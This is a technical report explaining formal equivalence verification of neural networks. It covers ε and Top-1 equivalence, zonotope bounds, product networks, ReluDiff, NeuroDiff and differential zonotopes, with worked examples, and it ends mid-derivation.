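# Differential verification of neural network equivalence with zonotopes and confidence thresholds

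## What does it mean to prove two neural networks equivalent?

Equivalence verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove claims about programs and machines. It compares two neural networks that do the same job, usually a trusted original (the reference network f1) and an altered version meant to replace it (the new network f2). A verifier is a program that tries to prove that f2 behaves like f1 on every input in a chosen set. "Behaves like" can be defined in several ways, and two networks may well be equivalent under one definition but not another.

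An equivalence proof is needed when someone has to change a network that has already been tested. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, for example, custom hardware filters collision data while the machine runs. A neural network could do part of this work by sorting particle jets into five classes, if it is small and fast enough. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, trained networks for this task, removed 10 to 50% of their neurons and trained the rest a little longer. One network, with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, classified 74.64% of the test jets correctly. With 20% of its neurons removed and one more pass through the training data, its accuracy was 74.60%. With 30% removed, its accuracy fell to 33.97%.

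The version with 33.97% accuracy is too inaccurate to install. For the version with 74.60% accuracy, it is harder to tell which results of the earlier tests still hold, and accuracy is a poor guide. The original network and this version each misclassify about a quarter of the jets, so they would disagree on 50.76% of the test set if they never misclassified the same jet. The actual disagreement is probably far smaller. The owner can measure it on the test set, but that measurement doesn't cover the other jets that the installed network will have to classify.

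### What a ReLU network computes, and what pruning changes

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer first takes an affine step, multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and adding a list of constants called biases. It then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. In a ReLU network, this function is max(0, z), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

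Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. It has inputs x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

- h1 = max(0, −2x1 + x2 + 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 + 2x2 + 1)
- y1 = 2h1 − h2 + 2 and y2 = −h1 − 2h2 + 2

The input (0, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 3, hence the outputs 3 and −6, and the network predicts class 1.

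Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to contribute little. *Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) describes a common variant in which an engineer sets the weights of smallest absolute value to zero and may then retrain the network with those weights held at zero. Other variants delete whole neurons, as in the collider networks. In the small example, deleting the weight 1 from x2 to the first hidden neuron changes h1 to max(0, −2x1 + 1) and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

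To measure how much the network has changed for inputs between 0 and 1, a tester might compare the old and new outputs at the four corners of that square. The outputs are identical at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but at (0, 1) they change from 3 and −6 to 1 and −5. A tester who skipped that corner would have reported no change.

A proof can cover all of the infinitely many points in the square at once. Since x2 lies between 0 and 1, the deletion lowers the input to the first ReLU by at most 1. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers, so h1 also falls by at most 1. Because h1 has weight 2 in the first output and −1 in the second, y1 falls by at most 2 and y2 rises by at most 1. These bounds cannot be tightened, because both changes reach them at the corner (0, 1).

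Nobody can prove by hand that two networks with thousands of neurons are equivalent, and compression methods have mostly gone without such proofs. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), whose *ReluDiff* introduced differential verification of neural networks, point out that compressed networks are typically justified by measured accuracy, which cannot establish how they behave on all inputs. *SimCert* (2026) still describes empirical evaluation as the prevailing practice for pruning.

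### The input region and the verifier's answer

The square in the example is an input region, the set X of inputs for which someone wants to prove the claim. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. For image classifiers, Teuber and colleagues use boxes around single pictures, letting every pixel vary by a few units. For the collider networks, they let each normalised input variable range over a certain number of standard deviations.

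An equivalence proof almost always has to be restricted to a region of inputs. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared a network for handwritten digits with pruned copies of it and at first allowed any image. Within a minute, their solver found disagreements on images that they considered irrelevant in practice. Training pushes networks to agree only near the training data, and they can diverge freely far from it. The proof covers only the chosen region, so anyone relying on it has to check that the inputs met in operation lie inside that region.

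Given two networks, a region and a property, a verifier like that of Paulsen and colleagues can return three answers: verified, falsified (with a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails) or unknown, when time or memory runs out. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, so its proofs can be trusted. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, though it may only ever return "unknown" for some true claims. Eleftheriadis and colleagues translate the question into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver. This approach can be both sound and complete, but they report that it does not scale to networks of realistic size because the underlying problem is computationally hard. VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool for differential zonotopes, is sound but not complete.

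Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. In practice, computers round numbers when running both the verifier and the deployed network, and Teuber and colleagues concede that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument that its proofs still hold under rounding.

### ε equivalence and Top-1 equivalence

Two networks f1 and f2 are equivalent in the strictest sense if f1(x) = f2(x) for every input x in X. Hardly any separately trained networks meet this standard, because training involves randomness, and pruning a network also changes its function. Researchers therefore mostly use two weaker properties.

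**ε equivalence** limits the numerical difference. Two networks are ε-equivalent on X if, for every x in X,

‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a list of numbers. From here on, this report uses the maximum norm, which is the usual choice, so the condition means that no single output differs by more than ε. Some papers write < instead of ≤, which makes no practical difference. The pruned example is ε-equivalent to its original on the square for ε = 2, but not for any smaller ε.

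The tolerance is measured in the units of the output, so it has no standard value. Teuber and colleagues use 0.05 for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions and 1.0 for networks that recognise digits. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest finding a value by trial, checking counterexamples one by one to decide whether a user would still regard the two outputs as the same.

**Top-1 equivalence** requires two networks to predict the same class, but their output values may differ. Two networks f1 and f2 are Top-1 equivalent on X if, for every x in X and every class k, whenever output k of f1 is at least as large as f1's other outputs, output k of f2 is also at least as large as f2's other outputs. To handle ties, Eleftheriadis and colleagues choose the class with the lower number, while Kleine Büning and colleagues only consider inputs on which the reference network has a single largest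 output.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.02 on the region, and that on one input f1 produces (1.00, 0.98) and f2 produces (0.98, 1.00). The networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.05, yet on this input f1 predicts class 1 and f2 predicts class 2. Conversely, doubling the weights and biases of any classifier's last affine step doubles every output but preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same. If the original outputs are 3 and −6, the new ones are 6 and −12, and the second output differs by 6, which is more than any small ε allows. Similarly, in both versions of the pruned example, y1 − y2 equals 3h1 + h2, and h2 is at least 1 everywhere on the square, so both always predict class 1 although their outputs differ by up to 2.

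Such mismatches also occur with real networks. The verdicts for ε equivalence and Top-1 equivalence differed on some of the digit-recognition problems that Teuber and colleagues examined.

Numerical closeness does protect the class when the reference network's margin, the output of the predicted class minus the largest rival output, is large enough. According to a lemma in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), the margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any output. With ε = 0.05, every input on which the reference network's margin exceeds 0.10 therefore keeps its class. The input above had a margin of 0.02, so this guarantee doesn't cover it. An ε proof settles the class for clear cases but leaves open the inputs near the boundary between two classes, where a changed network is most likely to change its answer.

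The two properties also behave differently over a series of updates. If version 2 stays within 0.05 of version 1, and version 3 within 0.05 of version 2, then version 3 may differ from version 1 by as much as 0.10. An owner who proves ε equivalence at each update should therefore compare each new version with the original or add up the tolerances. But if versions 1 and 2 always predict the same class on a region, and so do versions 2 and 3, then versions 1 and 3 do too.

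### What the proofs are good for

ε equivalence suits networks whose numbers matter in themselves, such as a controller that outputs a steering angle or a regression model that estimates a quantity. For classifiers, where usually only the winning class has consequences, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends Top-1 equivalence as the more relaxed and more useful requirement. Where that is still too strict, Kleine Büning and colleagues offer top-k equivalence, under which the reference network's class only has to be among the k largest outputs of the new one.

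After a proof of Top-1 equivalence, every earlier test of the predicted class inside the region has the same result for the pruned network, including the failures. After a proof of ε equivalence, numerical limits on the output still hold if they are loosened by ε. For example, if the original network's output stayed below 14.5 and ε is 0.5, the pruned network's output stays below 15.

Neither property establishes that the reference network is correct. Kleine Büning and colleagues found an image that the original network classified as a 5 and the half-pruned copy as a 0, and they judged the original to be wrong. An equivalence verifier still counts such an input against the new network. If both networks make the same mistake, the equivalence proof can still succeed, and the mistake remains. The method therefore requires good reasons to trust f1 beforehand.

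Pruning and retraining are the most common uses in this literature, but there are others. In student-teacher training, also known as distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a large one, and the two may have quite different layers. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared a digit classifier with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons to several such students, one of which had a single hidden layer of 30. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, and *CEG4N* (2022) requires the quantised network to be Top-1 equivalent to the original. Quantised networks seem to be easier to compare with their originals than pruned ones. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that quantisation largely preserved which neurons were active, whereas pruning could disturb this and make the search for a proof require more computation. An equivalence proof can also save work in later verification. Kleine Büning and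 colleagues propose compressing a large network, proving the small one equivalent on the region of interest, and then running all further verification on the small one.

Pruning a classifier almost always changes some of its predictions, so Top-1 equivalence typically fails once the region covers a large part of the input space, and most published proofs concern small neighbourhoods of individual data points. In the 2025 version of their work, Teuber and colleagues address this with a third property, which requires the two networks to predict the same class only where the reference network's confidence reaches a chosen threshold.

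## How are all inputs covered at once, and why does analysing each network separately fail?

A verifier can cover a whole input region at once by carrying a description of the region through the network. Abstract interpretation, a long-established way of analysing computer programs, does this with shapes. The verifier starts with a simple shape that encloses the region. For each layer, it computes a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous shape, so the final shape contains all possible outputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* that a property that holds throughout the final shape holds for every input in the region. If some point in the final shape violates the property, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point.

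The abstract domain, the family of shapes that the verifier uses, largely determines how many such spurious points appear. The simplest domain is boxes, which store one interval per neuron. Boxes need little computation but are imprecise for comparisons. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of two functions, 2.1x and 2x, with x between −1 and 1. Their output intervals are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting one from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The subtraction overestimates it because intervals don't record which input produced which value, so the result includes cases where x = 1 in one function and x = −1 in the other.

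General polyhedra can record such links, but they require a lot of computation. Zonotopes lie between boxes and polyhedra, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a good compromise between expressiveness and ease of computation.

### Zonotopes and the affine step

In a zonotope, every quantity has an affine form

c + g1e1 + g2e2 + … + gnen.

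Here c is the centre, the g's are fixed weights, and each variable e ranges over [−1, 1] independently of the others. An input between a and b becomes (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)e1. Quantities that depend on the same input share its variable. In the example above, x is e1, the two functions are 2.1e1 and 2e1, and subtracting them gives the exact difference, 0.1e1.

For a whole layer, the centres form a vector c and the weights form a matrix G, with one row per neuron and one column per variable. Each column, called a generator, holds the effect of one variable on all neurons of the layer. If the network multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds biases b, the new zonotope has centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. This affine step is exact, meaning that the new zonotope contains the image of every point in the old one and no other points.

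Bounds are just as easy to compute. An affine form is largest when variables with positive weights are 1 and those with negative weights are −1. Its values therefore range from c − S to c + S, where S = |g1| + |g2| + … + |gn|.

The small network from the pruning example shows both steps. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2. The first hidden neuron applies ReLU to −2x1 + x2 + 1, which becomes 0.5 − e1 + 0.5e2 and lies between −1 and 2. The second applies ReLU to x1 + 2x2 + 1, which becomes 2.5 + 0.5e1 + e2 and lies between 1 and 4.

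### The ReLU step

Let z be the input to a ReLU, with lower bound l and upper bound u. The verifier distinguishes three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and the new affine form is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output equals z, and the affine form stays as it is.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The graph of ReLU has a kink at 0 inside the interval, and no single affine form in the existing variables can reproduce it.

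For an unstable neuron, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines. The upper line joins the endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is

λ = u/(u − l),

and its equation is λ(z − l), or λz − λl. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin, so its equation is λz. The graph of ReLU bends upwards only at 0 and never rises above the line between its endpoints. It also never falls below λz, because λ lies between 0 and 1. The vertical distance between the two lines is −λl, a positive number since l is negative. The line halfway between them is λz − λl/2, and a new variable covers the distance from there to either edge:

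ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe_new, with μ = −λl/2.

In terms of the old form, the centre becomes λc + μ, each weight g becomes λg, and the new variable has weight μ.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound enclosure if the lines are far enough apart, but Singh and colleagues show that u/(u − l) gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. For an input between −2 and 2, this slope is 1/2 and the area is 4. A slope of 0 or 1 would double the area to 8.

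In the small network, only the first hidden neuron is unstable. With l = −1 and u = 2, the slope is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, so h1 becomes 2/3 − (2/3)e1 + (1/3)e2 + (1/3)e3. The slope has to multiply the centre as well as the weights. If the centre were left unscaled at 0.5 instead of 1/3, the whole band would move up by 1/6 and miss the true output, 0, on inputs where z = 0.

The second neuron is stable and keeps its form. The zonotope bounds the network's first output, y1 = 2h1 − h2 + 2, between −2 and 3.67. The output's true range on the square is −2 to 3, while interval arithmetic gives −2 to 5. The zonotope's bounds are tighter than the interval bounds because h1 and h2 share e1 and e2, but looser than the true range because of e3.

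A band wider than necessary makes the analysis less precise but keeps it sound. In a worked example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), a ReLU input lies between −1 and 1, for which the formula gives μ = 0.25. The example uses 0.5 instead and gets an output range of 0 to 3. With 0.25 the range would be 0 to 2.5, and the true range is 0 to 2. Both computed ranges are sound because they contain the true one, but the analysis could prove that the output stays below 2.6 only with μ = 0.25.

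The zonotope also retains information about individual inputs, which matters when comparing two networks. Choosing an input fixes e1 and e2, leaving only the error variables free, and the range of values the form can still take contains the network's output for that input. For example, at the corner (0, 1) of the square, e1 = −1 and e2 = 1, so h1 is bounded between 4/3 and 2, and its true value is 2.

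Each unstable neuron adds one variable, so the matrices grow with depth and with the size of the region. Singh and colleagues still ran their tool, DeepZ, on a digit-recognition network with 88,500 hidden neurons in an average of 133 seconds. It proved that the predicted class was stable for 97% of the images when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the proportion fell from 97% for changes of up to 0.1 to 37% for changes of up to 0.3. Some of the unproved images may actually change class under the larger perturbation, but wider regions also contain more unstable neurons, each of which adds error. DeepZ rounds its coefficients outwards so its bounds remain valid in floating-point arithmetic.

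### Subtracting two separate analyses

Zonotopes thus work well on a single network. An obvious way to compare two networks is to propagate the same input zonotope through each and subtract the results. A pair of one-neuron networks is enough to show what goes wrong. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and

- f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- f2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2).

The new network f2 differs from the reference network f1 by 0.1 in a single weight. Their ReLU inputs differ by −0.1x2, so, as in the pruning example, their outputs differ by at most 0.1|x2|, which is never more than 0.1. The difference f1 − f2 reaches 0.1 at (1, −1) and −0.1 at (1, 1), so a perfect verifier would report the interval [−0.1, 0.1].

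In the separate analyses, x1 is e1 and x2 is e2. The input to the ReLU of f1 is e1 − e2, with bounds −2 and 2. Hence λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, and the output is

0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5e3 + 0.5.

For f2, the ReLU input is e1 − 0.9e2, with bounds −1.9 and 1.9. The slope is again 0.5, but μ is 0.475, and the output is

0.5e1 − 0.45e2 + 0.475e4 + 0.475.

Subtracting the second form from the first gives the naive difference,

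−0.05e2 + 0.5e3 − 0.475e4 + 0.025.

The absolute weights add up to 1.025, so the computed range is [−1.00, 1.05], about ten times as wide as the true range. The shared variables do help, since e1 cancels completely and e2 almost does. Subtracting boxes, with f1 in [0, 2] and f2 in [0, 1.9], would give the even wider range [−1.9, 2].

Almost all of what remains comes from e3 and e4. These variables represent the errors of two separate ReLU enclosures, and the analysis treats them as unrelated even though they vary together. With a slope of 0.5, their exact values at each input are e3 = |x1 − x2| − 1 and e4 = |x1 − 0.9x2|/0.95 − 1. Both equal 1 at (1, −1), and both equal −1 at (0, 0). The upper bound of 1.05 requires e3 = 1 and e4 = −1 at the same input. No input does this, because x1 − x2 would have to be 2 or −2 while x1 − 0.9x2 is 0, and these two expressions never differ by more than 0.1.

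Making the weight change smaller hardly tightens the bounds. Even if f2 is an exact copy of f1, the naive difference is 0.5e3 − 0.5e4, with bounds −1 and 1, although the true difference is 0 everywhere. In the earlier example, only the small term in e2 and the shift in the centre come from the change between the networks. The rest comes from the verifier's imprecision in analysing each network separately.

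The same thing happens in larger networks. Suppose that an input variable has weight p in some output of f1 and weight q in the same output of f2. Let r stand for the weights of the error variables in f1 and s for those in f2. The naive difference then has the half-width

Σ|p − q| + Σ|r| + Σ|s|.

The first sum is often small when the two networks are similar, but Σ|r| and Σ|s| are added in full regardless. Every unstable neuron contributes a term to one of them, and later layers multiply these terms by their weights.

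The errors e3 and e4 are nearly equal, but using a single variable for both can give false bounds unless one network is an exact copy of the other. For the two networks above, replacing e4 with e3 turns the naive difference into −0.05e2 + 0.025e3 + 0.025, with bounds −0.05 and 0.10. The true difference at (1, 1) is −0.1, so the lower bound is wrong. A sound method needs a way to use the relation between the errors without treating them as identical. Differential verification does this by bounding the difference at each pair of neurons directly.

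### Product networks

Many verifiers accept only one network at a time, so to compare two networks, one can combine them into a product network. Its first layer feeds the same input to both. The hidden layers run side by side, with all weights between the two halves set to zero, and a final affine layer subtracts the outputs of f2 from those of f1. The verifier then bounds this difference as the output of a single network. For the running example, the product network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), and outputs the first minus the second.

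Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, describe a more general construction for merging two networks. If one network has fewer layers, it can be extended with identity layers, which pass positive numbers through unchanged. For two outputs a and b, two extra neurons compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). At most one is positive, so their sum is |a − b|, the size of the difference. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) likewise merges two networks. It bounds the distance between their outputs by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output a network can produce.

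The combined network represents the question exactly, but a zonotope verifier still loses precision when analysing it. In the example, the verifier performs the same ReLU steps as before, introduces e3 and e4, subtracts, and again obtains bounds of −1.00 and 1.05.

A tighter shape than the zonotope does not improve the bound. The tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and the input z and above by the line between the endpoints of the graph. Suppose a verifier uses this triangle for each neuron and finds the exact maximum difference by linear programming. At x1 = −0.9 and x2 = −1, the input to f1's ReLU is 0.1, and the upper line allows an output of 1.05. The input to f2's ReLU is 0, and the lower boundary allows an output of 0. The bound on the difference is still 1.05, and the corresponding calculation at (1, 1) gives −1.00. A verifier that encloses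 each neuron separately cannot use the fact that the two outputs rise and fall together.

Paulsen and colleagues observed this loss when they combined a network with an exact copy of itself and tried to prove, with two general verifiers, that the difference stays below a small bound. ReluVal, which propagates symbolic intervals and splits the input region, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which encloses neurons between linear bounds, could not prove the claim however long it ran, because it cannot refine its first answer. They also compared a small network with two hidden layers to a copy whose weights were rounded to whole numbers. Analysing the two separately bounded the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Keeping the inputs symbolic in a merged network narrowed this only to between −21.36 and 19.13.

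General verifiers can recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases. In the running example, four cases are enough, one for each combination of signs of the two ReLU inputs. If both inputs are positive, the difference is −0.1x2, and if both are negative, it is 0. If only the input of f1 is positive, the difference is x1 − x2, which is at most 0.1. If only the input of f2 is positive, the difference is −(x1 − 0.9x2), which is at least −0.1. A linear program solves each case exactly.

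The difficulty is the number of cases. With 20 unstable neurons in each network, there are 2^40 sign combinations, about a trillion. A good verifier discards most of them early, because corresponding neurons in neighbouring networks rarely have different signs, but it has to prove that the discarded combinations can't occur. Splitting the input region can also create many cases. Halving each input's range in the running example produces four boxes. Both neurons are stable on two of them, where the bounds are exact, but remain unstable on the other two, so the naive bounds only improve to [−0.53, 0.57] overall. Further cuts keep reducing the error, but networks with many inputs can be cut along many dimensions, so the number of boxes can grow quickly.

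Opinions differ on how serious this is, which depends on the strength of the general verifier. Habeeb and Prabhakar defend the reduction to a single network in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, 2024). They turn ε-equivalence into a reachability problem, run several existing tools on it and compare them with dedicated algorithms. According to their abstract, the approach has benefits, and some reachability tools suit the task better than others. Teuber and colleagues read the paper as challenging the earlier finding that product networks are inefficient.

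The challenge has some merit because the failures of ReluVal and DeepPoly, which Paulsen and colleagues examined in 2020, don't show that every later verifier must fail too. α,β-CROWN, for example, combines fast linear bounds with case splits on individual neurons. Product networks can also use each improvement in general verifiers without new theory, and they don't require the two networks to have matching layers.

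The argument above nevertheless applies to any verifier that encloses neurons one by one. Splitting can correct the resulting error, but it takes time to recover a similarity that was already clear from the weights. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced that VNN-LIB, a common language for verification queries, now supports queries about several networks. Users can therefore describe a comparison without building a product network by hand, but the tool that receives the query still needs a method for bounding the difference. Teuber and colleagues report that dedicated tools still have an advantage over current general verifiers, but only for networks with similar weight structures.

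## How does differential verification bound the difference between two networks?

Differential verification pairs each neuron of the reference network with the corresponding neuron of the new network and bounds their difference layer by layer. It also computes ranges for each network separately, which the ReLU steps require. Bounding the difference at each layer, instead of subtracting the results of two complete analyses, makes it possible to use the similarity of the weights before the errors of the separate analyses accumulate.

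Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification with the tool ReluDiff, and NeuroDiff followed in the same year. The differential zonotope method tracks differences in the same way but represents them with zonotopes.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff uses symbolic intervals, whose lower and upper limits are linear expressions in the network's inputs. For each pair of neurons, it stores one interval for the old neuron, one for the new neuron, and one for the new value minus the old. In Paulsen and colleagues' example, rounding the weights turns the neuron ReLU(1.9x1 − 2.1x2) into ReLU(2x1 − 2x2), with x1 between 4 and 6 and x2 between 1 and 5. The two ReLU inputs differ by 0.1x1 + 0.1x2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

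Both neurons are unstable. The old ReLU input lies between −2.9 and 9.3 and the new one between −2 and 10, so subtracting the separate output ranges would give −9.3 to 10. ReluDiff instead writes the new input as n + d, where n is the old input and d the difference, and bounds

ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n).

Since d is positive here, the new output can't be smaller than the old one. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the new output is also at most 1.1 larger, and the range shrinks to [0, 1.1]. For the whole network's output, ReluDiff bounds the difference to [−0.53, 6.81], which is less than a fifth as wide as the range ReluVal gives for the merged network.

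When a network is compared with an exact copy of itself, all weight differences are zero, so the difference stays zero after every layer. ReluDiff finished the proof for this case in less than a second, whereas ReluVal and DeepPoly failed.

If the bounds are too wide for a proof, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again on each part. To choose which input's range to split, it estimates how strongly each input can influence the difference between the outputs, multiplies this by the width of that input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. A verifier for a single network would instead split the range of the input that influences the output most. In one small example, x1 has more influence on the output than x2 does, but the two networks differ mainly in a weight that x2 passes through, so ReluDiff splits the range of x2.

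ReluDiff loses most of its precision at unstable neurons. There it usually replaces the symbolic limits on the difference with constants, which no longer record how the difference depends on the inputs. Take the running example from the previous section, f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), with inputs between −1 and 1. Before ReLU, f1's value minus f2's is −0.1x2. After ReLU, the best constant limits are −0.1 and 0.1. (The published algorithm is looser on one side. A footnote gives the tighter limit, which Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved when they submitted the paper.)

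These limits are correct, but they lead to loose bounds in the next layer. Suppose that each network has a second neuron, ReLU(1.1x2 + 2) in f1 and ReLU(x2 + 2) in f2, and that the output adds the two neurons. The second pair is always positive, so its difference is 0.1x2. With constant limits on the first pair, the bounds on the total difference are −0.2 and 0.2. The true difference never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, because the first pair's difference always lies between 0 and −0.1x2, which partly cancels the second pair's.

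Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replaced the constants with sloping limits. If the difference d before ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the difference after ReLU lies between

−l(d − u)/(u − l) and u(d − l)/(u − l).

In the running example, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so the limits are −0.05x2 − 0.05 and −0.05x2 + 0.05. Adding the second pair's 0.1x2 gives limits of 0.05x2 − 0.05 and 0.05x2 + 0.05. The resulting range, [−0.1, 0.1], is exact.

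NeuroDiff also introduces new symbols for the differences at some unstable pairs. Later layers carry the symbol instead of its limits. If the same difference then reaches the output along two routes with opposite signs, the two contributions can cancel. Paulsen and Wang show the effect of each step on a small network with rounded weights:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analyses, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
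| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping limits | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping limits and one new symbol | −1.65 to 1.18 |

NeuroDiff has to use these symbols selectively. The limits of a new symbol may refer to older symbols, and repeatedly substituting one into another takes a lot of computation. NeuroDiff therefore replaces these references with bounds, so adding a symbol in a later layer eliminates the earlier ones. It caps the total number of symbols and adds them mainly in the first layers, because errors introduced there can grow the most.

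Zonotopes don't have this problem, because none of their variables is defined in terms of another. A verifier can therefore keep the variables of all unstable neurons up to the output.

### Three zonotopes side by side

Teuber and colleagues carry three zonotopes through the layers together. Z1 encloses the values of the reference network, Z2 encloses those of the new network, and the differential zonotope D encloses f1's values minus f2's. The algorithm runs as follows:

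1. Set Z1 and Z2 to the zonotope of the input region. Set D to zero, since both networks receive the same input.
2. At an affine step, update D from the old Z2 and the two sets of weights, and then update Z1 and Z2 as usual.
3. At a ReLU step, update Z1 and Z2 first, because D sometimes copies their new forms, and then update D.
4. After the last layer, read the bounds on the output difference from D.

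The two networks need the same number of layers. If one layer is narrower than its counterpart, zero rows can fill the gap.

All three zonotopes share one list of variables, divided into four groups. The first group describes the input, such as e1 and e2 in the running example. The second contains the ReLU errors of f1, such as e3, and the third contains those of f2, such as e4. The fourth contains errors that arise only in D. Z1 uses the first and second groups, Z2 uses the first and third, and D may use all four. A zonotope that doesn't use a variable gives it weight 0.

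A variable shared between zonotopes must have the same value in each. The three zonotopes therefore allow a pair (x, y) only if one assignment of the variables gives x in Z1, y in Z2 and x − y in D. Athavale and colleagues point out that without this alignment, D would be no tighter than the naive difference.

### The affine step

Let x be the list of values in f1 before an affine step and y the corresponding list in f2. (The plain letters x and y stand for these values, while x1 and x2 remain the network's inputs.) The two networks compute W1x + b1 and W2y + b2. To express the difference in terms of x − y, subtract and add W1y:

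(W1x + b1) − (W2y + b2)
= W1x − W1y + W1y − W2y + b1 − b2
= W1(x − y) + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2).

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by the reference network's weights. The second comes from the change in the current weights and is proportional to the new network's values. The third is the change in the biases. D already encloses x − y and Z2 encloses y, so the new differential zonotope is

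W1D + (W1 − W2)Z2 + (b1 − b2).

To compute D, the verifier applies the matrices to the centres and generators and adds the coefficients of each variable. This step introduces no new error. Errors already in Z2 enter D multiplied by W1 − W2, which is small if the networks have similar weights.

ReluDiff uses the same decomposition with the roles of the two networks reversed. It multiplies the earlier difference by the new weights and the weight change by the old values, which is also correct.

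In the running example, the difference before the first affine step is zero, so the difference after it comes only from the change in weights. The weights are (1, −1) in f1 and (1, −0.9) in f2, which differ by (0, −0.1). Since x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, D becomes −0.1e2, with no e1 term because x1 has the same weight in both networks.

### The ReLU step

For a single pair of neurons, let x be the ReLU input in f1, y the ReLU input in f2, and d = x − y their difference, for which D holds an affine form. Each neuron can be negative, positive or unstable over the region, which gives nine cases. In the table, e is a new variable, and κ, λ, μ and ν are derived below.

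| x in f1 | y in f2 | ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) | New form in D | New variable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | no |
| negative | positive | −y | −y, from Z2 | no |
| positive | negative | x | x, from Z1 | no |
| positive | positive | d | d, unchanged | no |
| unstable | negative | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x), from the new Z1 | no |
| negative | unstable | −ReLU(y) | −ReLU(y), from the new Z2 | no |
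| unstable | positive | d + max(0, −x) | d − κ1x + μ1 + μ1e | yes |
| positive | unstable | d − max(0, −y) | d + κ2y − μ2 + μ2e | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d | λd + ν − μ + μe | yes |

Six of the cases need no new variable. In the first four, neither ReLU's input range crosses zero, so the difference is 0, x, −y or d, and an existing form describes it. In the next two, one neuron always outputs 0, so the difference depends only on the unstable neuron. The analysis of that neuron's own network has already enclosed its output and added an error variable, so D can copy the enclosure and its variable. The copy has the usual approximation error of a single-network ReLU step, with no additional error.

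#### One unstable and one positive neuron

Suppose that x is unstable and y is always positive. Then ReLU(y) = y. For x, use the identity

ReLU(x) = x + max(0, −x),

in which the second term cancels x whenever x is negative. Subtracting y gives

ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) = x − y + max(0, −x) = d + max(0, −x).

D already has a form for d, so only max(0, −x) needs an enclosure. This is ReLU applied to −x, and the band from the single-network analysis fits it. If x lies between l1 and u1, then −x lies between −u1 and −l1, and the band has the slope

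κ1 = −l1/(u1 − l1)

with respect to −x. The result is −κ1x + μ1 + μ1e, with μ1 = κ1u1/2.

If x is positive and y unstable, the same reasoning gives

ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) = x − ReLU(y) = d + y − ReLU(y) = d − max(0, −y),

with κ2 and μ2 computed from the bounds of y.

The new error μ1 is always less than −l1/2, where l1 is the computed lower bound on x. Since y is always positive in this case, a negative x is closer to zero than to y. Similar neurons therefore produce a small error here, provided that l1 is reasonably tight.

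This case does not need a new variable. Because max(0, −x) equals ReLU(x) − x, enclosing it produces exactly the same error as enclosing ReLU(x), and Z1 already has a variable for that error. Teuber and colleagues add a separate variable anyway, which is sound but means the analysis treats two copies of the same error as unrelated.

#### Two unstable neurons

When both neurons are unstable, the difference after ReLU depends on the inputs x and y as well as their difference d = x − y. With d = 0.1, the difference after ReLU is 0.1 if both inputs are positive, 0 if both are negative, and in between if x is positive and y is negative. Since ReLU is a non-decreasing function and never enlarges a difference, the result lies between 0 and d.

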